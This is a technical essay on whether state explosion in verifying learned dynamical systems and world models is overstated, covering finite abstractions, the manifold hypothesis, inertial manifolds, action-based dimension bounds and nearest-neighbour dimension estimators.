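# Low intrinsic dimension of learned dynamics, and whether state explosion is overstated

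## What is the argument that state explosion is overstated?

State explosion is the exponential growth in the number of cases a computer must check to prove something about a system as the number of variables describing that system increases. The name comes from model checking, a technique from the early 1980s. A model checker takes a system with finitely many states and a requirement written in logic, searches the states exhaustively, and returns either a proof that the requirement holds or a run of the system that breaks it. Clarke, one of the technique's inventors, named state explosion as its main disadvantage in *Model Checking*, the abstract of a talk at a NASA symposium. Clarke considered the problem inevitable in the worst case, but reported considerable progress over 27 years on kinds of systems that occur often in practice.

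Engineers want the same sort of proof for robots and vehicles, whose states vary continuously, and for neural network models of such systems learned from data. No computer can list infinitely many states, so a standard method divides them into finitely many cells and checks every path from cell to cell. The number of cells usually grows exponentially with the number of variables. The counter-argument is that this is far more cells than necessary, because real systems seem to use only a small, low-dimensional part of the space that their variables span, and perhaps only that part needs cells.

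### From a robot to a finite system

For example, a robot might move around a square room, ten metres on a side. Two numbers describe its position. It steers using a ring of 24 laser range sensors, each of which measures the distance to the nearest wall or obstacle in one direction. A neural network turns those readings into the next movement. Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025), in *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*, treat a robot of this kind as a system with 26 variables, two for position and 24 for the readings.

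The robot and its room form a dynamical system, which consists of a set of possible states, called the state space, and a rule that takes each state to the next one. A state is a list of numbers that determines what happens next. The rule is x(k+1) = f(x(k)), where x(k) is the state at step k. Often nobody can write f down, so a learned dynamics model replaces it with a function, typically a neural network, fitted to recorded pairs of a state and its successor. A world model is a learned model that predicts how an environment changes, often in response to actions.

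Leaving aside the range readings, we can divide the floor into 100 squares, each one metre wide, and treat each square as one state of a new, finite system. We draw an arrow from square A to square B whenever at least one point in A has its successor in B. *An Information Theory of Finite Abstractions and their Fundamental Scalability Limits* (Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer, 2025) defines a finite abstraction this way. A set of states with a list of permitted moves is called a transition system. Suppose the robot moves 40 cm east from every point in some square. It stays in the square if it starts in the western 60 cm and crosses into the next one otherwise, so the square gets two arrows. The robot's exact position determines where it goes next, but the abstraction allows two moves because it records only which square the robot is in.

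Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, applied this to a laser-guided robot in a room with polygonal obstacles. They begin with an arrow between every two cells. They delete an arrow only when a solver shows that the network's response to the laser readings cannot take the robot from any position in the first cell into the second. Next they mark every cell that touches an obstacle or the outer wall as unsafe. They then mark every cell with an arrow into an unsafe cell, and repeat this step until no new cells are marked. The robot can start safely from any cell that remains unmarked.

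No real run from an unmarked cell can end in a pillar. If one did, each of its steps would correspond to an arrow, so the arrows would form a path from the starting cell to an unsafe cell, and the backward marking would have marked the starting cell. The argument relies only on the fact that every real trajectory appears among the abstract ones. This property makes the method sound, meaning that its verdict "safe" is never wrong as long as its stated assumptions hold.

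The abstraction includes every path a robot could follow, along with some that no robot could, so an "unsafe" verdict may be a false alarm. *Neural Abstractions*, by Abate, Edwards and Giacobbe, describes its procedure in the standard terms as sound but not complete.

Arrows computed from a learned model are proved only for the model, so a further step is needed to extend the proof to the original system. Abate and colleagues train a network to imitate known dynamics, then use a solver to certify that the two never differ by more than a fixed amount anywhere in the region of interest. If the abstract system may deviate from the network's prediction by that amount at any moment, it contains every trajectory of the original. The certificate covers the worst point in the region, so a good average score on test data cannot replace it. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works,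 makes the broader point that predictive accuracy alone does not establish a world model's safety, because errors in observation, memory or dynamics can propagate into unsafe decisions.

### What useful cells cost

Soundness alone is easy to achieve. If the whole room is a single cell with one arrow from the cell to itself, every real trajectory lies inside the abstraction. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer use this extreme case to show that such an abstraction also permits every sequence of positions, including those that pass through the pillar, and so can't be used to prove anything.

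Less extreme partitions fail in a subtler way. Suppose the robot drives east and drifts north by at most 5 cm per step, so that after five steps it has drifted at most 25 cm. With one-metre squares, the abstraction allows it to move one row north at every step, because a robot at the northern edge of its square could cross, and the abstract state doesn't record that the robot has only just entered at the southern edge. After five steps the abstraction allows a drift of five rows, or five metres, so a pillar four metres to the north sets off a false alarm. With 10 cm squares, the same five moves come to about half a metre and the false alarm disappears, but the grid needs 10,000 squares instead of 100.

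The number of cells in a grid grows exponentially with the number of variables, n. If each axis has length L and each cell has side s, the grid has (L/s)ⁿ cells. Ten cells per axis make 100 cells in two dimensions and 10²⁶ in 26. A computer that visited a billion cells a second would need about three billion years to visit them all, not counting the time to draw any arrows. Halving the side of the cells multiplies their number by 4 in two dimensions and by about 67 million in 26.

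Researchers who build abstractions agree that state explosion is the main obstacle. Delimpaltadakis and Gleizer describe a "consensus" that, for a given accuracy, the size of an abstraction scales poorly with the dimension of the system. They write that decades of work had produced no formal theory of this trade-off between size and accuracy, and they give a lower bound on the error of an abstraction of a given size. In their 2026 survey, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, Samari, Abate and colleagues write that the resources needed typically grow exponentially with both the state dimension and the input dimension, because designing a controller also requires dividing up the possible commands. Abate and colleagues noted in 2022 that the largest nonlinear model in the field's annual competition had seven variables.

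The exponential count comes from dividing the state space into cells, however, and some proofs don't need cells, such as the barrier certificates that Samari and colleagues review. A barrier certificate is a function on the state space with a level that encloses all the starting states and excludes all the unsafe ones, together with a proof that the dynamics never carry a state across that level. But if the search for such a function fails, we learn nothing about whether the system is safe.

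### The dimension of the states that occur

Nearly all of those 10²⁶ cells describe impossible situations, such as a robot in the exact centre of an empty ten-metre room with a wall half a metre away on every side. The grid includes them because it treats the 26 numbers as independent. But as long as the walls don't move and the robot keeps the same heading, its position determines all 24 readings.

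Two notions of dimension come apart here. The ambient dimension is the number of variables in which someone records a state, 26 for this robot. The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent coordinates needed to locate a point within the set of states that occur, and that is 2. (Let the robot turn as it drives and it becomes 3.)

Sun and colleagues exploited the gap without using these terms. They divided up the floor rather than the much larger space of readings, so that within each region a given beam always strikes the same edge of the same obstacle. Inside such a region the processed readings are an affine function of position (a linear function plus a constant), so each region becomes a flat two-dimensional patch in the space of all recorded numbers. Neighbouring patches don't always join, because when the robot passes the corner of a pillar, a beam that had been striking the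 pillar suddenly reaches the wall behind it.

A manifold is a set that looks like flat space of some fixed dimension near each of its points. The surface of a ball is a two-dimensional manifold in three-dimensional space. A thread in a room is close to a one-dimensional manifold, since the distance along the thread locates any point on it. The robot's states form several manifold pieces side by side, which is good enough for counting.

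The covering number of a set is the smallest number of balls of a given radius that together contain it. Fifty balls with a radius of 1 cm can cover a thread one metre long, however it bends. Covering a box one metre on each side, which could hold the thread, takes at least 239,000 of the same balls. Halving the radius roughly doubles the number needed for the thread and increases the number for the box about eightfold. In general, the covering number of a well-behaved set of dimension d grows like C/rᵈ as the radius r shrinks, and the exponent does not depend on the dimension of the surrounding space.

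The constant C does matter. Ten kilometres of thread packed into the same box can come close to every point in it, so at a radius of 1 cm the thread's covering number is comparable to that of the box. Dimension determines how quickly the covering number grows as the balls shrink, but its value at the resolution a proof needs also depends on the length or area of the set.

### What machine-learning researchers claim about dimension

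The manifold hypothesis is the belief that real data have low intrinsic dimension. In an early statement of it, quoted in *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2022), Cayton (2005) says that the dimensionality of many data sets is "only artificially high", because a few underlying parameters generate the thousands of recorded features. In *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (2013), Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan attribute the low-dimensional structure to constraints from physical laws. One of their examples is a set of pictures of a solid object under changing light and camera angle. They treat the hypothesis as something to test, and ask how many samples a test would require.

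Later statements of the manifold hypothesis include qualifications that matter for verification. In its simplest form in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024), the hypothesis is that high-dimensional data of interest *often* lie on an *unknown* manifold of lower dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Rügamer, 2026) describes the data as lying "on or near" such a manifold, and reports that the hypothesis's validity remains debated even though many researchers credit it with part of deep learning's success.

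The argument is much weaker if states lie only near a two-dimensional sheet rather than exactly on it. Suppose each range reading has an independent error of up to 1 cm. The possible states then form a thickened sheet, which has all 26 dimensions if the position estimate is noisy too. When cells are much larger than 1 cm, the sheet still looks two-dimensional, and a count based on two dimensions is about right. As cells shrink below 1 cm, the exponent rises back towards 26.

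According to *Resolving Memorization in Empirical Diffusion Model for Manifold Data in High-Dimensional Spaces* (2025), researchers commonly use the manifold hypothesis to explain why machine-learning models avoid the curse of dimension in practice. But that explanation is about learning, which tolerates exceptions. A model can be wrong on one state in a million and still have an excellent test score, whereas a proof that leaves out one reachable state in a million may miss a crash. In *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis*, 20 linear directions account for 91.5% of the variance in a set of images, each a list of 110,592 numbers. A statistician can reasonably call that concentration, but a verifier still has to bound the other 8.5%.

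### Hopes for world models that a machine can check

The number of states has become a practical concern in AI safety because several proposals depend on a world model that supports proofs. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes systems with a world model, a safety specification, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee that the AI meets the specification with respect to the model. The model need not be complete, but it should cover all the future effects that bear on the specification and, where feasible, overapproximate them. This is the containment requirement from the robot's room at a much larger scale. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research direction but warns that sound abstractions of physical laws "remain challenging to construct".

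In August 2023, Dalrymple published *A list of core AI safety problems and how I hope to solve them*, which relies on formal verification throughout. A commenter objected that the state space of any such world model would be too large for model checking, even in principle. Dalrymple accepted much of this. He agreed that grouping continuous states into finite sets was critical, imagined that most or all of the groupings would be learned, and did not expect existing model checkers to scale well. But he argued that sound probabilistic bounds can be obtained in finite time even for a continuous model, and that if the bounds are too loose to justify confidence in an AI's policy, the policy would not be used. He looked to AI-guided proof search and world models assembled from parts to make verification scale.

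Delgrange (2026), in *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably*, wants agents to learn "verifiable world models", which predict well and permit formal analysis. He grants that exhaustive exploration of large state spaces is impractical in open-ended domains, and that current estimates of abstraction error are conservative. *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026) instead writes the world model as a human-readable program, which is exact where the governing law is known but covers less than a learned model would.

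Neither Dalrymple nor Delgrange bases his argument on low intrinsic dimension. Reed and colleagues come closest, because they build their abstractions in a compressed space and report large gains in scalability. But they report these gains for only a handful of test systems and do not say that state explosion in general is overstated.

### Four premises

So the argument has to be assembled from parts that different people hold. Written out, it needs four premises:

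1. The states that occur fill a low-dimensional set.
2. The number of cells a proof needs depends on the dimension of that set and not on the number of recorded variables.
3. It is possible to find the set.
4. Every state that matters for safety lies in it.

A proof needs all of these conditions, or a substitute for any that fails. In a room with fixed, known walls, they take almost no work to establish. The geometry shows that position determines the readings, a grid on the floor has 100 cells, a floor plan gives the readings at every point, and every collision happens at some position on the plan.

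Small changes to the example break the premises one at a time. If ten people walk about in the room, their positions add 20 coordinates to the robot's two, and the states that occur no longer form a low-dimensional set. It may be possible instead to verify the system in smaller parts and combine the results, an approach that Samari and colleagues treat as one of the three pillars of their field. If the room is empty but the robot's controller responds very differently to tiny differences in position, the set of states is still two-dimensional. However, the cells may have to be so small that dimension is a poor predictor of how many are needed, and a barrier certificate might work better than any grid.

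Without the floor plan, the low-dimensional set still exists, but someone has to locate it from samples. The usual substitute is a larger set with a safety margin, plus a proof that no trajectory leaves it, which samples alone do not provide.

The premise about safety can fail even when the other three hold. Delgrange gives the example of a warehouse delivery robot, trained mostly in the main corridor, that discovers a rarely visited shortcut. Its world model predicts that the shortcut is safe, but the route has forklift traffic that the robot has never seen. The robot can collide with a forklift unless the verifier marks the route as uncertified. Marking it keeps the proof sound, but the robot has to take a longer route.

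## Why might a controlled system visit only a low-dimensional set of states?

The argument against state explosion assumes that the states that occur fill a low-dimensional set. In a system that obeys known equations, this might be true for three common reasons. Physical constraints, such as a hinge, rule out most combinations of the recorded numbers. Friction and other energy losses make different motions converge. And a controller that computes each action from the current state allows fewer combinations than an operator who can do anything at any moment. A verifier has to know which of these reasons applies, because physical constraints still hold when the controller fails, but the limits it imposed may not.

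### Hinges and conservation laws

A pendulum, for example, is a weight on a rigid rod of length ℓ that swings in a vertical plane. A camera might record four numbers: the weight's position relative to the pivot, x and y, and its velocity in each direction. The rod forces x² + y² = ℓ² and makes the weight move at right angles to the rod. These two constraints remove two dimensions, so an angle and an angular velocity are enough to specify any state. If the pendulum also loses no energy, a given swing stays on a one-dimensional curve of constant energy.

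Cheetah, a simulated running robot in the MuJoCo physics engine, is a larger example. Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris (2025), in *Geometry of Neural Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces*, use it to illustrate a task with fewer degrees of freedom than recorded variables. The robot has seven rigid pieces connected by six joints, and its controller sets the torque at each joint. If the pieces could move freely in space, we would need 84 numbers to describe their state, because each piece has three coordinates of position, three of orientation, and a velocity for each of the six. Because the joints hold the pieces together and the robot moves only within a plane, we need just 18: two coordinates for the robot's position, one for its tilt, six for its joint angles, and nine velocities.

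No choice of torques can add a nineteenth dimension. The 18 is a structural bound, a limit on dimension that follows from equations or constraints that hold in every case under study. It still holds if a motor jams or the controller has a bug, but not if a hinge breaks. In the plane, a broken hinge lets two pieces move apart in two directions. This adds two coordinates and two velocities, so a proof that covers broken hinges has to start from 22 dimensions.

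In a controlled system, conservation laws restrict the states less reliably than hinges do, because actuators can add energy and momentum. A motor at the pendulum's pivot can move the pendulum from one constant-energy curve to another, so that its states fill two dimensions again.

### Friction, attractors and inertial manifolds

A pendulum in air ends up hanging still, wherever it started. Its attractor, the set that trajectories approach in the long run, is a single point, which has dimension zero.

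The pendulum approaches its final state but never exactly reaches it. Under a smooth differential equation, two different states never merge in finite time, so a two-dimensional patch of starting states stays two-dimensional as it shrinks. If its width halves every second, a patch one metre wide takes ten seconds to shrink to about a millimetre. After that, it is effectively a point on a grid with centimetre cells. Until then, a verifier has to cover the whole patch, and a crash may well happen in those ten seconds.

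Researchers have measured this kind of collapse most thoroughly in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation, which they use as a simple stand-in for turbulent flow:

∂u/∂t = −u ∂u/∂x − ∂²u/∂x² − ν ∂⁴u/∂x⁴

Here u(x) is the velocity at point x on a ring of length L, and ν is the viscosity. The second-derivative term adds energy, the fourth-derivative term removes it from short waves, and the product term transfers it between waves of different lengths. A state is an entire curve, so the state space has infinitely many dimensions. Mathematicians have still proved that this equation has an inertial manifold, which is a smooth surface of finite dimension. Trajectories that start on this surface stay on it, and all others approach it exponentially fast.

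For L = 22 and ν = 1, the dimension of that surface appears to be 8. Ding, Chaté and colleagues (2016), in *Estimating dimension of inertial manifold from unstable periodic orbits*, simulated the equation with 62 numbers per state and followed small disturbances along its trajectories. Eight kinds of disturbance kept mixing with one another, while the rest died away separately. Six different calculations gave 8, as did each of 400 repeating orbits analysed separately. This count excludes one dimension, the mean velocity, which is conserved and which they set to zero. The idea that the number of mixing disturbances equals the dimension of the manifold is still a hypothesis. *An improved approach for estimating the dimension of inertial manifolds* (2025), which presents a way to do the count that needs less computation, also describes it as one.

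The number of dimensions grows with the size of the ring, and Vinograd and Clark Di Leoni (2026) explain why in *A model for the dimension of the inertial manifold*. A wave with wavenumber k gains energy at a rate k² and loses it at a rate νk⁴, where ν is the viscosity. Summed over all wavenumbers from 0 to a cutoff K, the gains and losses are K³/3 and νK⁵/5, which balance when K = √(5/(3ν)). Waves shorter than this cutoff hardly matter. A ring of length L has room for LK/(2π) waves up to the cutoff, and each takes two numbers to describe, so the dimension should be about (L/π)√(5/(3ν)). With ν = 1, this gives 9, 18 and 27 for rings of length 22, 44 and 66, compared with earlier numerical estimates of 8, 18 and 28. In their largest case, with L = 100 and ν = 0.01, the formula gives 411 and their neural-network estimate is 410 ± 10.

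I would not call a dimension of 411 low, because a grid in that many dimensions would be too large to build. Dissipation makes the dimension finite, but with ten cells per axis, the three rings above would need 10⁸, 10¹⁸ and 10²⁸ cells. State explosion still occurs, but it now depends on the length of the ring instead of the number of recorded variables.

The formula is also not a bound. Vinograd and Clark Di Leoni describe their argument as heuristic, and the proven bounds are far weaker. *The numerical computation of unstable manifolds for infinite dimensional dynamical systems* (2018) cites one of L^2.46 for ν = 1 and calls such estimates very pessimistic. Taken at face value, that bound allows about 2,000 dimensions at L = 22, many more than the 62 numbers in the simulation. A proof could rely on the figure of 2,000 but not on the figure of 8. Ding and colleagues note that even the existence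 of an inertial manifold is an open problem for the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe real fluids.

### What a controller does to the dimension

A controller can raise or lower the dimension of the set of states a system visits. Suppose we record a trolley's position x on a rail, its velocity v, and the push a it receives. If an operator can choose any push at any moment, the recorded triples fill three dimensions. If a feedback controller always applies a = −2x − 3v, they lie on a plane. This rule brings the trolley to rest at x = 0 from any starting point, so the triples approach a single point over time.

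Zeng, Linot and Graham (2022), in *Data-driven control of spatiotemporal chaos with reduced-order neural ODE-based models*, observed both effects in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation at L = 22 with four jets added. They estimated dimension with autoencoders, networks that compress a state into a few numbers and then rebuild it. With the jets off, the rebuilding error dropped sharply once the network could keep eight numbers. With the jets firing at random, the error dropped sharply at nine and again, by less, at eleven, and they chose to keep twelve. They attribute the increase to the jets pushing the state off its natural attractor, which gives the manifold some thickness. The jets also change the mean velocity whenever their pushes don't cancel, so it is no longer conserved.

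Next they trained a policy (a rule that maps each state to an action) by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy by trial and error to increase a reward. From 15 new starting states, the policy steered the flow to the same steady state, in most cases within about 150 time units. Because a steady state is a single point, the long-run dimension fell to zero. But this steady state is unstable, and without control the flow returns to chaos, so a proof that covered only the neighbourhood of that point would no longer apply if the jets failed. If the jets fired at random, even the eight-dimensional manifold would be too small to contain the flow's states.

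### A bound from the number of actions

Tiwari and colleagues ask whether the number of actions alone limits the dimension of the states that trained policies attain. They assume control-affine dynamics without noise:

ds/dt = g(s) + h₁(s)a₁ + … + h_d(s)a_d

The drift g is how the state changes when nobody acts, and h_j is the direction in which action j pushes it. For the trolley, the state is s = (x, v), the drift is (v, 0), and the push acts along (0, 1).

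The policy is a neural network with one hidden layer of n units, trained by policy gradient, which repeatedly makes small changes to the weights in a direction that increases the expected reward. To simplify the mathematics, the analysis replaces the network with an approximation that is linear in its weights. It also lets n grow to infinity while the learning rate shrinks to zero, and assumes exact gradients of the value function (the expected future reward).

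The theorem applies to a large collection of such networks, all trained for the same amount of time from different random initial weights, then each run from the same state s for a time of at most δ. As n grows, the states they reach converge to a sum of two parts. The first concentrates around a manifold of dimension at most 2d + 1, and the probability that it lies further than D from the manifold falls exponentially with D. The second is a remainder of order δ³.

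The proof uses a Lie series, which is a Taylor expansion for motion along a field of directions. If X(s) is the right-hand side of the equation above with the policy's actions filled in, then

s(t) = s + tX(s) + (t²/2)X′(s)X(s) + terms of order t³

where X′ is the matrix of partial derivatives of X. Tiwari and colleagues sort the terms in t and t² by direction. Those that involve only the drift trace a single curve as t varies, which takes one dimension. Those along h₁ to h_d take d more. The rest arise because the directions h_j themselves change as the state moves, and they contain products of two actions. In the limit of a very wide network these products cluster around average values, so the terms stay close to another d fixed directions. That makes 2d + 1. Everything of order t³ or higher goes into the remainder, because tracking it gets exponentially harder. Halving δ cuts the remainder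 to about an eighth.

This list of directions leaves out one second-order effect. If a trolley starts at rest and a push gives it constant acceleration a, it moves a distance at²/2 in time t. That distance is too large to be part of a remainder of order t³, and none of the listed directions includes it, because the drift is zero at rest and the push acts only on velocity.

The bound still holds, by a simpler count. Up to second order, the state depends only on 2d + 1 numbers: the elapsed time, the d initial actions and the d rates at which those actions are initially changing. This count doesn't require a wide network or training. It works for any smooth policy whose derivatives have a common bound, and even for a smooth schedule of actions fixed in advance. So the low dimension here comes mainly from looking at a short time. Keeping the third-order terms would add the second derivatives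 of the actions and raise the count to 3d + 1.

The theorem replaced a stronger claim in *On the Geometry of Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Spaces* (Tiwari, Gottesman and Konidaris, 2023), that the set of all states any smooth policy could attain at any time has dimension at most d + 1. The proof describes nearby states by one action and how long the agent holds it, which takes d + 1 numbers. But an agent that changes its action along the way has more numbers to choose, so d + 1 is too low over longer times.

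### The experiments

Tiwari and colleagues tested the 2025 bound on four MuJoCo tasks (Walker, Cheetah, Pendulum and Reacher, according to their conference slides). They trained agents, recorded the states the trained agents visited, and estimated the dimension from distances between neighbouring states. All four estimates were far below the number of recorded variables. They were also below the bound of 2d + 1, which is 13 for Walker and Cheetah, with six actions each, and 5 for Reacher, with two. In the 2023 tests, on a slightly different set of tasks, the estimates were close to d + 1, or about 7 for Cheetah.

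These simulators fit the assumption of no noise very well. In the 2023 work, repeating the same action from the same state 100 times gave outcomes that differed by no more than rounding error. The agents in the dimension tests fit the assumption of a wide network less well. Their hidden layer had 400 units, but on Cheetah the linear approximation earned the same reward as an ordinary network only when the hidden layer had more than about 32,000.

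The other experiment used a chain of integrators, in which each variable is the rate of change of the one before and the controller sets the rate of change of the last. For example, the three variables could be a trolley's position, velocity and acceleration, with the controller setting how fast the acceleration changes. Tiwari and colleagues built chains with 3 to 10 variables and a single action. They drew 1,000 random policies from their family of linearised networks, ran each for five time units, and collected 500,000 states. Even with ten variables, the estimated dimension never exceeded 3, which is 2d + 1 for a single action.

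That result doesn't follow from the theorem, because with δ = 5 a remainder of order δ³ need not be small. The policies were also random rather than trained. Still, the experiment suggests that smooth feedback policies with limited weights can keep the dimension low for longer than the theorem guarantees.

### What a verifier can use

Tiwari and colleagues chose the chain because it is fully reachable. A single input can steer it from any state to any other under open-loop control, where the action depends on time rather than on the state. The states that the sampled policies attain fill about three dimensions, while the states reachable under some control fill all ten. A software bug, a faulty sensor or another round of training could change the sequence of inputs and take the chain somewhere that no sampled policy went. The chain also shows why the older bound, d + 1, was too low. With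 three variables and one action, the bound is 2, but an agent that varies its action can reach a three-dimensional set.

The theorem concerns one starting state and many policies, whereas a verifier usually has one finished policy and many starting states. The dimension is easier to count in the verifier's case. Without noise, one policy and one starting state produce a single curve, of dimension 1, however many actions there are and however long the run. If the starting states fill p dimensions, the curves from all of them fill at most p + 1. For example, a Cheetah that always starts in exactly the same pose traces a curve, but if it can start in any pose at any speed, its states fill all 18 dimensions. No smooth policy can reduce that number in finite time, although a good one may squeeze the set until it is very thin.

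Neither count holds if a random disturbance acts on every state variable, because the possible states then have full dimension after any length of time, however short. *From Ticks to Flows* (Tiwari, Kotwal and Konidaris, 2026) extends the earlier framework to random transitions and random exploration by the agent. Its main result is an equation for how the distribution of states shifts with each training step, rather than a result about the distribution's dimension.

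A sound proof needs a distance from the manifold that no state exceeds. A probability that falls exponentially with distance doesn't provide one, even without noise, because it never reaches zero. The remainder is easier to handle. If an engineer can show that it is at most Ct³, for a known number C, then the manifold thickened by that amount contains every state for one short step. But the next step may begin anywhere in the thickened set, with new actions and new rates of change. For a family of policies on Cheetah, two steps involve 26 numbers, so the bound on dimension exceeds the 18 that the hinges guarantee.

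If the bound of 13 dimensions held everywhere and for all time, which is a generous assumption, a grid with ten cells per axis would have 10¹³ cells. A computer that visits a billion cells a second could get through them in about three hours, compared with about 30 years for the 18-dimensional grid. But ten cells per axis is very coarse for a running robot. With a hundred per axis, the 13-dimensional grid has 10²⁶ cells, as many as the laser-guided robot's 26 variables needed with ten per axis. And if a motor sticks or the control software crashes, only the bound of 18 still applies.

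## How low are the measured dimensions, and how reliable are the estimates?

The bound of 18 dimensions for the simulated robot Cheetah follows from its joints. Nobody can derive such a bound for a video of a fire or for the internal states of a neural network, so researchers estimate the dimension from samples. These estimates describe only the recorded states. They range from 2, for pictures of a dot on a white background, to 43, for a large collection of photographs. All are far below the number of recorded variables, and the true dimensions probably are too. But even the better estimators miss the true dimension by 10 to 20 percent on a recent benchmark, and leaving out a single coordinate can make a proof in a reduced space fail.

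Strictly speaking, a finite data set has no intrinsic dimension. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods* that one curve can pass through every point of any such data set, so the points alone are always consistent with dimension 1. Intrinsic dimension is a property of the support of the distribution that produced the points, which is the smallest closed set that contains all of the distribution's probability. Estimating that dimension requires assuming that the support doesn't bend too sharply between neighboring samples.

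### Dimension from the distances between neighbours

Most popular estimators rely on how quickly the number of neighbours around a point grows with distance. If samples lie evenly over a d-dimensional set, the number within a distance r of any sample grows in proportion to rᵈ. Doubling r therefore takes in about twice as many points on a line, four times as many on a surface and eight times as many in a solid.

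TwoNN, which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017, needs only two distances per point: r₁ to its nearest neighbour and r₂ to its second nearest. Let μ be the ratio r₂/r₁. The nearest neighbour lies somewhere inside the ball of radius r₂, and if the density is uniform there, every position in the ball is equally likely. The probability that it lies within r₂/m of the centre is therefore the smaller ball's share of the volume, which is (1/m)ᵈ. In other words,

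P(μ > m) = m⁻ᵈ

In one dimension, half of all points have a second neighbour more than twice as far away as the first. In ten dimensions, only about one in a thousand does. It follows from the formula that the logarithm of μ has an average of 1/d, so we can estimate d by averaging the logarithms over N points and inverting the result:

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N)

Suppose four points have the ratios 1.5, 1.2, 1.9 and 1.3. Their logarithms are about 0.41, 0.18, 0.64 and 0.26, which add up to 1.49, so the estimated dimension is 4/1.49, or about 2.7. Four points are far too few for a reliable estimate. If the ratios are independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.7 to 5.9. With 10,000 points, the random error would fall to about 1%. The remaining errors would come from the assumption of uniform density, and adding more points wouldn't necessarily reduce them.

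The other common choice is the maximum-likelihood estimator of Levina and Bickel, from 2004. It uses the k nearest neighbours of each point x. If T_j is the distance from x to its j-th nearest neighbour, the local estimate is

d(x) = (k − 1) / [ln(T_k/T₁) + ln(T_k/T₂) + … + ln(T_k/T_{k−1})]

For a point whose four nearest neighbours are 2, 3, 4 and 5 cm away, the logarithms of 5/2, 5/3 and 5/4 add up to 1.65, and the estimate is 3/1.65, or about 1.8. Levina and Bickel assume that the density is constant within the neighbourhood, so that neighbours appear independently as the radius grows, at a rate that at any given radius depends only on the density and the dimension d. Under this assumption, the formula gives the value of d that makes the observed distances most probable.

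Levina and Bickel averaged these local estimates over all the points. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) uses a later correction that averages the reciprocals of the estimates and inverts the result. With k = 2, this version is exactly the TwoNN formula above. A larger k reduces the random error but widens the neighbourhood, so the density may vary and the set may curve within it.

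### Films and photographs

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, studied videos of nine physical systems, including several pendulums, a lava lamp and a fire. Each frame has 128 × 128 pixels in three colours, or 49,152 numbers. A single frame shows the angle of a pendulum but not how fast it is swinging, so they gave a neural network two consecutive frames and trained it to predict the next two. The network compressed each pair of frames into a latent vector, a list of numbers hundreds of times shorter. They then used the Levina–Bickel estimator to estimate the dimension of the set that these vectors form.

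Physics gives the true dimension of some of the systems. A single pendulum has two state variables, and a double pendulum has four. Chen and colleagues describe their estimates as highly accurate for every system whose dimension they knew. Nobody knew the true dimension of the fire, so they could say only that the ranking of the systems looked reasonable.

They also tried the more direct method of shortening the latent vector until the predictions broke down. The predictions deteriorated long before the vector's length reached the true number of variables, so the layer size a network needs doesn't measure intrinsic dimension. A network may need dozens of latent numbers to learn a pendulum well, even though the vectors it produces lie on a two-dimensional surface.

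Pope and colleagues estimated the dimension of standard image collections, also in 2021. Each picture in ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, has 150,528 numbers. The estimated dimension was 26 with k = 3 nearest neighbours, 38 with k = 5, and 43 with k = 10 or k = 20. Over the same range of k, the estimate rose from 7 to 13 for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 13 to 26 for the small photographs of CIFAR-10. When they took random pairs of classes from ImageNet and shrank the pictures to 32 × 32 pixels, they got 15 to 22. The ImageNet estimate therefore depends on the neighbourhood size, the resolution and the choice of pictures, but every estimate is thousands of times smaller than the count of numbers in a full-size picture.

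"The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning" checked the method on realistic images made by a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a list of random numbers into a picture. The paper used a GAN with 128 inputs, fixed all but ten at zero, and generated pictures of basenjis, a breed of dog. Because only ten numbers varied, the pictures could have at most ten dimensions, and the estimates settled around 10 as the sample grew. This is good evidence that the estimator can handle the complicated geometry of images when the dimension is about 10. It is weaker evidence for an estimate of 43, because the number of samples required rises steeply with dimension.

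Another reason not to read 43 as the dimension of a dynamical system is that photographs record where things are but not how they are moving. If single frames of a video fill d dimensions, pairs of consecutive frames can fill up to 2d. A pendulum's frames, for example, form a one-dimensional set, but its states form a two-dimensional one because they include both position and velocity. A world with 43-dimensional frames could therefore have as many as 86 dimensions once motion is included.

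### The latent states of world models

Recent work measures dimension directly inside world models, usually in small simulated environments. *Sensorimotor World Models* (Ivashkov, Balestriero and Schölkopf, 2026) starts with a coloured dot on a white square. Each action sets how far the dot moves horizontally and vertically. An encoder converts the picture, which has 12,288 numbers, into a latent state of 64 numbers. One network predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action, and another infers the action from two consecutive latent states. Without the second network, the encoder could make prediction trivial by mapping every picture to the same point.

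After training, the 64-dimensional latent states had collapsed onto the true two dimensions. Ivashkov and colleagues measured this with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the perpendicular directions in which a cloud of points varies most. Two directions accounted for essentially all the variance. A square grid of dot positions mapped to a nearly square grid in the latent space.

In experiments with two dots, the latent states had four significant directions when the dots were controlled independently and two when they moved together. When the agent controlled one dot and the other moved at random, the pictures varied in four ways, but the latent states still had only two significant directions because the encoder dropped the random dot. That dot's position doesn't help to identify the action, and its movements are unpredictable, so keeping it would only have increased the training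 error.

The last result limits what we can infer about an environment from its latent dimension. A smooth encoder can lower the dimension of a set but can't raise it, so the dimension of the latent states is a lower bound on the dimension of the pictures. Here it was half the true value. Someone who measured only the latent states would conclude that the environment had one moving object and miss the second, which would matter to a verifier if the second dot represented a pedestrian.

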